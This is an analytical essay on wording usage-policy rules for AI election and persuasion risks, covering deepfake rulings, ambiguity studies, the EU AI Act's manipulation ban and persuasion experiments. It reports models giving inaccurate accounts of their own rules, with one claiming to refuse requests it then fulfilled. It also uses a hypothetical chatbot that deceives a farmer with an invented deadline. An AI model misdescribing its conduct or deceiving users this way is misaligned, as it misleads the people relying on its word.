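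The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute election material. To break it, a person had to do all of the following:

- Distribute audio or video that someone had digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record.
- Choose material showing a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not. (The law also covered election workers and voting equipment.)
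- Choose material that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or, for workers and equipment, to falsely undermine confidence in the result.
- Know that the material was false, or recklessly disregard whether it was.
- Distribute it within a set period around an election.

Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. Parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in a format the law prescribed.

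Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck the law down in August 2025. Most of the reasons in his final order, *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025), had nothing to do with vagueness. The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and it treated broadcasters and candidates more leniently than Kohls. California compared the law to defamation and fraud laws, but Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie and been harmed by it, while AB 2839 required only that harm was likely. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that it could have used less restrictive means.

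The judge also held the law void for vagueness. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he noted that California could not say whether the Harris video broke the law, and he found no "objective, workable standards", a phrase from *Mansky*, for deciding what harms a candidate's electoral prospects. AB 2839 had some of the features that saved Rockford's noise ordinance, including a fixed period and a guilty state of mind. But it lacked an observable harm like stopped lessons, which a headmaster can recognize, because nobody can tell whether a parody is likely to cost a candidate votes.

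*Kohls* is weaker evidence about wording than *Mansky* because Mendez ruled against California on several grounds, and the state would still have lost if it had defined electoral harm precisely.

The companion law, AB 2655, required large social media platforms to police and label some altered political content. Mendez held that Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, overrode the state law. He did not rule on the free-speech arguments, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban*. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs on AB 2655 in January and March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, does not appear to have ruled.

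Ten days after suing California, Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, filed a similar suit against Minnesota's deepfake law, which covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. In the first ruling, in January 2025, a federal judge refused to block the law. The judge reasoned that Kohls was in no danger of prosecution because nobody would believe his labelled parodies, and that Franson had waited too long to ask. This gave Kohls the answer that California's lawyers could not give him, but a satirist who leaves off the label still has to guess whether a reasonable person would believe the fake. X brought its own challenge to the Minnesota law that April.

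In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters also relied on the First Amendment in ruling for a political action committee in Montana. Before that year's midterms, Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. A company that wants to copy a tested legal definition of a deceptive deepfake therefore has few options.

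### Three clauses in Anthropic's policy

None of these decisions binds Anthropic, but they suggest some questions for checking a draft clause. Do users and reviewers understand its main words the same way? Does a violation require a particular purpose? Can reviewers check their answer against something other than their own opinions?

Anthropic's policy prohibits creating or spreading "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". Suppose a reporter asks Claude to help with an article alleging that a builder and two councillors rigged the bidding for a dam. The article describes a conspiracy and targets the people in it. The clause doesn't require the narrative to be false, so it could prohibit the article even if the allegation is true and the article is good journalism. The words "meant to target" don't narrow the clause much, since every allegation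 of a plot accuses somebody.

A sensible reviewer would let the reporter carry on, probably by reading "conspiratorial" to mean paranoid or discredited. But then the reviewer needs a mental index of discredited accusations, much like the one Minnesota's officials needed for party platforms, and that index changes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped. The clause fails because reviewers who went by what was respectable at the time would have reached different verdicts in April and June.

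The elections section prohibits "false or misleading information" about candidates, parties, policies, voting procedures and election security. This wording works for voting procedures, because the county publishes the polling hours and any reviewer can look them up. It is too vague for parties and policies. Reviewers can often tell whether a claim about a party is false, but "misleading" is usually harder to apply. Suppose a leaflet correctly reports that a party voted against a hospital bill, but omits that it had voted for a more expensive one. To call this misleading, a reviewer has to decide what a fair account would have included, and the party's supporters and opponents will disagree about that. The clause also doesn't require intent, so it lacks even the protection that AB 2839 gave to honest mistakes.

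The clause on fake personas passes the vagueness test because a user knows whether a persona is invented and what it is for. The clause covers people who create or operate invented personas, accounts, outlets or organisations "in order to mislead people" about their origin, about how widely a view is held, or about whether they are dealing with a human. Its examples include sockpuppets and astroturfing. These are trade terms of the kind the Court accepted in *Connally*, and anyone who sells such services knows what they mean.

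It is less clear how the clause applies to pen names. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* essays under the single name Publius, which hid who they were and how many of them there were. The best reading is that the clause allows a pen name that withholds the author's identity but not one that gives readers a false identity. A nurse could then blog as "a worried nurse," but a lobbyist could not. Anthropic could state this more plainly. Unlike the similar rule in the disinformation section, this clause has no exemption for disclosed parody, but it hardly needs one, since someone who discloses a parody isn't trying to mislead.

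A clause can pass this check and still be hard to enforce. Everyone may agree that the lobbyist's blog is forbidden, but Anthropic may not know that the nurse is a lobbyist.

### The case for open wording

Drafters often choose loose words on purpose. A precise rule lets dishonest users see exactly how far they can go, as with the consultant who asks for 49 letters when the cap is 50. Precise rules also go out of date. OpenAI's 2021 rule against tweet generators would not cover a network of fake news sites, but Anthropic's general rules against deception covered such sites before it added a clause naming them. Courts don't demand perfect precision either. Marshall wrote in *Grayned* that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language."

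The argument about ageing is weaker for a company than for a legislature. Congress may take ten years to amend a statute, while Anthropic promises to revise its policy as it learns of unanticipated risks, and has done so repeatedly. A company can also adopt Sotomayor's remedy without going to court, by publishing an authoritative reading of its own clause. Minnesota's list of examples in *Mansky* made the law less clear, so a company's examples have to follow from a principle that someone can state.

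The argument about evasion is stronger, since people who run influence operations read the rules and adapt. But it justifies open-ended wording about methods much better than open-ended wording about the offense itself. A ban on making one author look like many "by any means" covers techniques that nobody has invented yet, and an honest user can still tell that it doesn't apply to her. The word "conspiratorial" leaves the offense undefined. It may catch a few more propagandists, but the reporter with the bid-rigging story can't know in advance whether it will apply to her.

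## Do different readers apply the same rule in the same way?

In *Connally*, the justices assumed that ordinary readers would disagree about the Oklahoma wage law, but they did not test this. A researcher can test it by giving several readers the same rule and cases, then counting how often their verdicts differ. Since 2025, a few groups have done this, mostly with AI models as the readers, though one study used about 300 American adults.

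### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five open-weight models on 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles for training Claude. The models read real chatbot conversations and judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule. These rules govern what a model writes, while a usage policy governs what customers do with the model. But a company that uses a language model to enforce its policy gives that model much the same task.

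They scored disagreement as *entropy*. If p is the share of judges who say that a reply complies, the entropy of their verdicts is

D = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

D is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. It rises steeply at first. With five judges, a single dissenter gives 0.72 and a 3 to 2 split gives 0.97. A rule's score is the average of D over all the conversations.

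For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested, and for two of those rules, in more than 85%. One of these two required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things. Most people who use a chatbot aren't asking about equality, which probably explains much of the disagreement. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets one, a strict judge would fail the reply because it doesn't mention equality, while a lenient judge would pass it because it doesn't deny equality.

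He and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a model proposed new wordings for five divisive rules, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. Here one model served as all the judges, working under twelve different instructions adapted from how courts read statutes. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose. The table gives average entropy over 5,000 conversations that the researchers did not use in the rewriting.

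| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect the right" | contain nothing that "violates the right" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
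| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Changing a few words cut disagreement by between 72% and 95%. But the first three edits turned a duty into a prohibition. Every judge can now pass the spreadsheet formula, which doesn't oppose torture but plainly doesn't promote it. A usage policy would gain less from this kind of edit because most of its clauses are already prohibitions.

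The average can also hide disagreement on the cases that matter. If 50 of the 5,000 conversations concerned an election, and the judges split evenly on every one, those 50 would add only 0.01 to the score. A company that wants to know whether a clause on persuasion is clear has to test it on borderline political requests, which are rare in everyday traffic.

The edits may also have changed what the rules require. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial shift in meaning for the versions in the table. However, a neutral account of how a regime tortured its prisoners doesn't break a ban on promoting torture, but it arguably breaks a duty to oppose it.

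The second remedy kept the rules unchanged but gave all five models instructions for interpreting them. Across the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was highest, or nearly so, without these instructions. The main text charts the reductions but gives no figures, and their size depended on the rule. Many different instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule that replies should show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit".

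Narrowing the set of permitted readings can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that it can't. Their claim holds if the instruction leaves only one reading. But suppose eleven of the twelve readings allow a letter and one forbids it, so that disagreement (D) is 0.41. If a new instruction rules out ten of the eleven that allow it, the two remaining readings conflict and D rises to 1.

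### The DELTA score

Twelve instructions to one model are a thin substitute for a varied public. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure disagreement among people, or among AI models playing different people. Each reader applies a policy to a set of cases. For each case, let x be the average verdict, counting "permitted" as 1 and "prohibited" as 0. The case scores

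4x(1 − x)

and the policy's DELTA score is the average over all the cases. The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half, where it equals one quarter, so multiplying by four puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is also twice the chance that two verdicts picked at random will differ.

If 24 of 30 readers would permit a speech and 6 would prohibit it, x is 0.8 and the case scores 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. An even split scores 1. If readers divide 24 to 6 on five cases out of twenty and agree on the other fifteen, the policy scores 0.16. A 24 to 6 split would score 0.72 under entropy, so the choice between the two measures matters much less than the choice of cases and readers.

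Anyone can lower a policy's score by picking easier cases, and Dong and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only when the policies share the same cases and readers. A company can therefore use DELTA to choose between two drafts of a clause, but not to set a single pass mark, such as 0.3, for every policy.

### Referees on a campus

For the human study, which concerned speech at universities, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a near copy of the *Brandenburg* test. They also paraphrased 20 real controversies from databases kept by the free-speech group FIRE. In one case, an English instructor shared an article about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and added, "If you're gonna shoot, man, don't miss." In another, a professor hung a flag in support of the police on an office door.

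Ten Republicans, ten Independents and ten Democrats rated each policy. Each person applied two policies to all 20 cases. Their instructions were to act like a referee applying the rules of a game, and to set aside their opinions of both the speech and the policy.

The researchers then ran the same exercise with simulated readers. One model invented 30 people with opposing interests, and a second model answered as each of them. The simulated and human scores ranked the 20 policies, all on one subject, in a roughly similar order. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The alternatives did much worse. Scores based on how concrete a policy's words are had almost no relationship to the human scores, and a model that rated each policy's ambiguity directly did only slightly better.

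Simulated readers could therefore help a company find the worst clauses in a draft before it pays people to check them. The test can be small, because rankings from ten simulated readers and ten cases had an average correlation of 0.87 with rankings from the full set. Real people may be less consistent than simulated ones, however.

Two of the 20 policies deal with the boundary of incitement, which American courts spent half a century drawing. One is the near copy of *Brandenburg*, and the other prohibits expression that a reasonable person would take as encouragement to violence. Comparing their human scores would be useful to anyone drafting a clause on incitement, but the paper's text and tables don't give a score for either policy. Dong and colleagues wrote the first as an example of clear wording, but they assumed that clarity when designing the study, and they don't report the policy's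 results separately.

A lawyer who knew *Hess* would permit the instructor's post under the first policy, because the post calls for no particular crime at any particular time. Readers who don't know *Hess* may take "imminent" to mean "quite soon". Under the second policy, a reader has to decide whether a reasonable person would see the post as encouragement to the next gunman or as a bitter joke, and most people imagine a reasonable person who is rather like themselves. The second policy probably divides readers more, especially across party lines, but the first may divide them more than lawyers expect.

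### Wording that sounds precise

A drafter who finds a clause clear on rereading has learned very little about how other people will apply it. To show this, Dong and colleagues built an artificial set of policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Half of the policies used loose, rhetorical language but depended on a feature of the cases that two groups of readers saw the same way. The other half used concrete, administrative language, but their central terms meant different things to the two groups.

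Using only simulated readers from both groups, DELTA ranked the ten loosely worded policies as the ten least ambiguous. Models that judged the text alone put the policies in nearly the reverse order, even when they were told to consider how people might disagree. The researchers designed the set of policies to produce this reversal, so the result shows that precise-sounding wording can divide readers, but not how often it does.

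The same thing could easily happen with a rule on persuasion. Readers could disagree about how to apply a clause that forbids "attributing to a candidate a position contrary to the candidate's recorded votes", even though it sounds easy to check. Suppose a senator voted for a 900-page budget, one page of which raised the fuel tax. Opponents will say that the senator voted to raise the tax, and supporters will say that the senator voted to keep the hospitals open. The rule "don't trick people out of their vote" sounds vaguer, but almost everyone would agree that it forbids a text message with the wrong polling date.

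Drafters sometimes accept loose wording because they hope both sides will agree to it. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more support from both main camps, and in the energy consultation they won somewhat less. This is weak evidence because the ambiguity scores came from simulated readers, but it does not support the hope that a vague clause in a company's policy will please everybody.

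### One list of principles, several models

If a company replaces the model that enforces its policy, the policy's effect may change even though its text stays the same. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied this with pairs of chatbot answers. A model read a principle and two answers, then voted for the answer the principle favoured or marked the principle as not applicable.

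When two different models both thought that a principle applied, they voted the same way about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When a single model judged the same answers against the same principle twice, its votes matched about 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from individual models judging inconsistently, which a company could reduce by running each check several times. The rest seems to come from models interpreting the same words differently.

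When Clifford and colleagues rewrote the principles, agreement between models rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, well within the margin of error. The gains were far larger in a study by He and colleagues, but they tested their new wordings on one model under different instructions. They also selected wordings for agreement, while Clifford and colleagues selected theirs mainly for how well they predicted people's preferences. The two results don't contradict each other, but a company shouldn't assume that wording tuned on one model will produce the same agreement in another.

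Clifford and colleagues found a second source of disagreement in how to combine conflicting principles. They compared two methods, a model that read the whole list and gave one verdict, and a majority vote over the individual principles. The two methods agreed 73% of the time, and 78% after rewriting. Usage policies mostly avoid this problem because breaking one clause is enough for a violation, but it still arises where an exemption in one section overlaps with a ban in another. A reviewer judging a labelled parody of a candidate, for example, has to decide whether the exemption in Anthropic's disinformation section also applies to its elections section.

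### Asking the model what it allows

A user who is unsure about a rule might ask the chatbot. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether such answers are reliable. Mittal asked four models to describe their policies on 45 categories of sensitive request, then sent each model requests from those categories in new conversations. On average, behaviour matched the stated policy about 25% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B and 80% of the time for o4-mini, though o4-mini gave no usable description for 13 of the categories. All four models described the same type of policy, such as refusal without exceptions, in only five categories.

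One category was religious proselytising, a lawful and very old form of persuasion. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it always refuses such requests, but then complied with all ten, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the path to enlightenment. A user who had first asked whether it would help would have been wrongly told no.

Mittal compared the models with their own descriptions of their rules, not with their developers' policies, so the study doesn't measure how well anyone enforces a usage policy. The models also had to state a policy in one sentence, which may have pushed them towards absolute claims they wouldn't otherwise make. Still, a chatbot's account of its own rules is a poor substitute for the company's authoritative reading.

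### Agreement and correctness

All these measures give better scores for more agreement, but a group can agree on the wrong answer. Suppose five judges each reach the right verdict in 80% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. They will be unanimous in only about 33% of cases, but their majority vote will be right in 94%. Five identical copies of one of these judges would be unanimous every time, so their entropy would be zero, but they would be wrong in 20% of cases, more than three times as often as the independent judges' majority vote.

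Real panels of models fall between these extremes. Two of the five judges that He and colleagues used came from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Disagreement also depends on the models' settings. Dong and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in their simulated readers because such reasoning tends to make answers converge. A company could therefore improve a clause's score by switching reasoning on, without changing the clause.

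Legal scholars have raised the same problem about judges who consult chatbots on the meaning of statutes. Stein (2026) distinguishes a reliability gap, where a method gives inconsistent results, from an epistemic gap, where the results don't measure the right thing. Models have trouble with both. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, 2025) found that changing the format of a question could completely change a model's reading of a legal text, and that models' readings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

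It isn't obvious what counts as the correct reading of a company's own rule. The drafters could decide a few dozen test cases and check how often reviewers and classifiers reach the same decisions. That would show whether a group consistently misreads a clause, but not whether users read it differently from the company. If every reviewer at OpenAI took "scaled" to mean more than ten emails, enforcement would be consistent but would still surprise a volunteer who took the word to mean thousands. A good test panel therefore needs ordinary users as well as staff.

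Some disagreement comes from missing facts rather than from wording. Suppose 30 readers apply Anthropic's clause on fake personas to the forty letters about the dam. If they know that forty residents will each sign one letter, perhaps 29 would permit the letters, for a DELTA score of 0.13. If they see only the request, as Anthropic does, they have to guess who will sign, and they might split 18 to 12, for a score of 0.96. The clause is the same in both tests, so the missing fact accounts for the whole difference. A company could test each draft clause both ways. If readers disagree even with all the facts, the drafters should change the wording. If they disagree only when they see what the company sees, better wording won't help, because the rule depends on a fact the company can't observe.

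## Can a rule depend on how persuasive or manipulative a message is?

People who worry about AI propaganda often worry more about a message's effect on its readers than about who sent it. A rule could target that effect directly by forbidding messages that manipulate people or persuade them too well. The European Union has such a rule in its main AI law, the AI Act, which has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

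### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies to anyone who sells or uses an AI system that influences people through subliminal techniques, which they don't consciously notice, or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. For the ban to apply, the technique must also aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

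The Act does not define the three kinds of technique, so the European Commission offered definitions in guidelines published in February 2025. Under these guidelines, subliminal techniques are ones people can't notice, such as flashing an image too quickly. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Although the Act uses the word "purposefully", the Commission would apply the ban even to a system that learned to manipulate from its training data without anyone intending it.

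Suppose the company behind the dam runs a chatbot that buys land in the valley. The chatbot falsely tells a farmer that all his neighbours have signed and that the offer ends at midnight, and he sells for half what the farm is worth.

| Element | The Commission's reading | The farmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | False information that deceives, or pressure that exploits a bias | An invented deadline and invented signatures |
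| Material distortion | A substantial influence on behaviour, more than a minor one | He sells that night |
| Impaired decision | A substantially reduced ability to weigh the options, risks and benefits | He doesn't know that he could wait |
| Significant harm | Serious physical, psychological, financial or economic damage | He loses half the value of his farm |

Now suppose the chatbot tells the same farmer that all his neighbours support the dam, and he votes for it. His decision is just as distorted, but it is hard to say what significant harm he has suffered. The Commission doesn't include a changed vote among its main types of harm, although it accepts that broader harm to society may compound the others. Much deceptive political persuasion therefore probably falls outside the ban. A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to get a person's explicit consent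 before using their personal data to target them online.

### Manipulation and lawful persuasion

The Commission treats lawful persuasion as outside the ban and gives several signs of it: the persuader is open about the attempt, provides relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Persuaders may also appeal to emotion. A manipulator usually works covertly and exploits psychological weaknesses. The Commission also considers consent. In one of its examples, an app that teaches a language with subliminal cues isn't manipulative if its users know about the cues and freely agree to them.

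Openness is the most useful of these signs because an official can check it, for example by finding out whether the land-buying chatbot told the farmer who was running it. But the Commission also describes persuasion as "aligning interests and benefits for both parties", and few campaign speeches would meet that description. An activist who asks a supporter to spend every Saturday at the dam site is asking for a sacrifice. The Commission adds that a practice is more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with data protection and consumer law. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it doesn't help anyone recognise manipulation where no other law applies.

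Accuracy is not a complete defence either, because the Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which true information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision. The Commission also borrows that law's "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. An authority would normally ask whether the technique was likely to impair the decision of an average member of the targeted group. If the manipulation was highly personalised, the authority could consider the particular victim instead.

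The consumer version of this test is explicitly not statistical, so nobody has to show that some percentage of customers changed their behaviour. Courts use their own judgement about how a typical consumer would react. This makes the element easier to prove, but it means an official has to predict how an imagined reader would respond rather than establish what effect the message had. American judges who applied the "clear and present danger" test had much the same problem.

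### Enforcement and amendment

Almost two years after the ban took effect, no decision under Article 5(1)(a) appears to be public, so nobody knows how much impairment an authority would consider "appreciable". The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, emphasises in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

Part of the delay is administrative. Member states had to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over the developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing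 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). But the first test of the Act's enforcement concerned incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

EU legislators amended Article 5 in July 2026 without weakening the ban on manipulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, lists ten prohibited practices, up from eight. Both new bans took effect on 2 December. One covers systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The other covers child sexual abuse material.

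The ban on intimate images is much easier to apply than the ban on manipulation. An official can look at the picture and ask the person in it whether they agreed, without estimating how it affected anyone who saw it. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list the body parts concerned and exclude cartoonish depictions. Officials must still use some judgement, because a developer whose system was not intended for such images is liable only if the images were reasonably foreseeable and its safeguards were inadequate.

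### Anthropic's version

Anthropic prohibits customers from deploying, developing or supporting a product that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The wording resembles Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, probably because the Commission expects AI developers to exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use. But unlike the Act, Anthropic's clause doesn't require material distortion, a changed decision or significant harm.

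The difference matters for one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers this chatbot lawful because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Anthropic's clause has no such exception, so the operator would have to argue that the techniques don't impair anyone's decisions. A shop's chatbot that invents a deadline to sell a €5 phone case would probably violate Anthropic's clause, but not the Act.

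Anthropic has less to prove than a European regulator, but most of what it does have to prove is vaguely defined. The clause also applies to a "product or service", so it may not cover a user who asks for one manipulative letter. The clause works best when Anthropic can see the technique. For example, if the dam company builds its land-buying chatbot on Claude and instructs it to invent deadlines, Anthropic can read the instruction. If Anthropic interprets "to distort behavior" as describing a purpose, it doesn't need to know whether any farmer believed the chatbot.

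### What makes AI persuasive

To write a rule based on how much a message persuades people, policy writers would need some idea of which messages have large effects. The biggest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

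The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinion by almost 12 points. In a follow-up one month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of an earlier version's effect remained. The table compares what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
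| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimate) | 1.6 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

Facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy the researchers tried. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two techniques from the psychology of persuasion: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

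Lin and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Nature* in 2025. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbot moved opposing voters by up to about 4 points out of 100 in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland, relying mainly on facts and evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI did better than expert persuaders in written conversations, so human skill doesn't set an upper limit on these effects.

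These results count against banning the most persuasive messages, because a rule against the strategy that worked best would forbid the residents' secretary from asking for a letter full of evidence about the dam. They also weaken one argument for rules like OpenAI's against targeted messages. If personalisation adds less than half a point, those rules need another justification, such as privacy or the volume of messages.

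A critic could reply that giving people many facts isn't the same as good advocacy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and nobody can check that many in nine minutes. By the Commission's standard, someone who can't evaluate the information hasn't been given a proper chance to decide. This is a fair worry about a chatbot that makes claims quickly, though less so about a letter that people can reread. But a planning lawyer's objection to the dam might contain 200 facts, and an enforcer would still have to decide how many are too many.

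### The effect of a warning

The same message can also affect people very differently depending on what they know when they read it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants beforehand, but not others, that companies or other people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the outcomes included which of two charities they chose to receive a $100 donation. In the other, 1,216 Americans discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5.

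The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take did not significantly improve on the general warning. The warning also did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

A short notice is much easier to require than a limit on persuasiveness, and a company can check whether a chatbot displays it. It also fits the Commission's emphasis on openness. But the experiments don't show that people became better at resisting manipulation in particular. Participants may have discounted sound arguments along with weak ones, and Orchinik and Rand recommend research on whether warnings also reduce beneficial persuasion. Participants also read the warning immediately before a conversation, and a notice that people see every day could lose its effect.

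### What an average can't prove

All of these figures are averages. For any one reader, the effect of a leaflet is the difference between two opinions:

effect = opinion after reading the leaflet − opinion without reading it

Nobody can observe what one person thinks both with and without reading a leaflet. Asking her before and after doesn't solve the problem, because she may also have talked to a neighbour or watched the news in between. An experiment avoids this by comparing large groups, but it estimates only the average difference. A 10-point average could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest did not move. In the second case, a regulator might have good reason to worry about the people who moved 50 points.

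Suppose 1,000 people read a leaflet against the dam and another 1,000, chosen at random, do not. In the vote, 540 of the readers and 500 of the others oppose the dam. If the leaflet didn't push anyone the other way, it changed about 40 votes. The chance that it changed the vote of any particular reader who opposed the dam is then only 40 in 540, or about 7%. Such a leaflet would be very useful to a campaign, but no one could show that it changed a named person's vote, let alone that it did so by manipulation.

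Evidence of how a message affected one person is sometimes much better. The farmer can testify that he would have waited if he had known the deadline was false, and the chatbot's records will show what it told him. There may also be detailed records when serious harm follows months of conversation with a companion chatbot. An effect-based rule therefore works better in cases like these than for political messages, where many influences compete and the secret ballot hides how each person voted.

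### Could accuracy be the line?

The best argument for a usable limit comes from the same experiments, in which models usually became less accurate as Hackenburg and colleagues made them more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in an average condition.

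A company can check the claims in a text without knowing who will read it. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Honest persuaders would apparently lose little persuasiveness under an accuracy rule. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points without significantly changing their persuasiveness.

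If false claims aren't what persuades people, as the fabrication result suggests, then removing them won't make a model much less persuasive. An accuracy rule would also miss a slanted selection of true facts. It might affect one side more than the other, since Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Those candidates' supporters would face more violations and might suspect the checker of bias.

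The rule would also be unreliable for single messages. If a message makes five claims, each with an independent 16% chance of being inaccurate, the chance of at least one error is 58%, so a rule that allowed no errors would forbid more than half of such messages. A rule that allowed up to 30% of claims to be inaccurate would still forbid about 18% of them by chance, because two errors out of five would exceed the limit. Over thousands of conversations, these chance differences largely average out. An accuracy limit could therefore work as a test of a chatbot that a campaign wants to release to the public, but it would work badly as a rule for each letter that someone writes.

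### Thresholds for models

AI developers have tried to set limits on persuasion for whole models. The evidence supports these limits better than rules for individual messages, because a limit on a whole model can be based on an average effect. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks, included persuasion among those risks. Its most serious level, "Critical", described content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

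OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the framework to risks that are "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable", and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It would rely instead on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, on its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. OpenAI would thus rely partly on its usage policy to address a risk that model tests had been supposed to address. The campaigning ban depends on topic and scale, so it applies regardless of how persuasive a message is.

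One critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk of persuasion, given how persuasive models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to evaluate before a model's release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from addressing it.

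The measurability argument is only partly right. Hackenburg and colleagues showed three months later that researchers can measure average persuasion quite precisely. But they measured agreement with policies, and nobody has a comparable way to measure how much severe harm a 12-point shift in opinion would cause.

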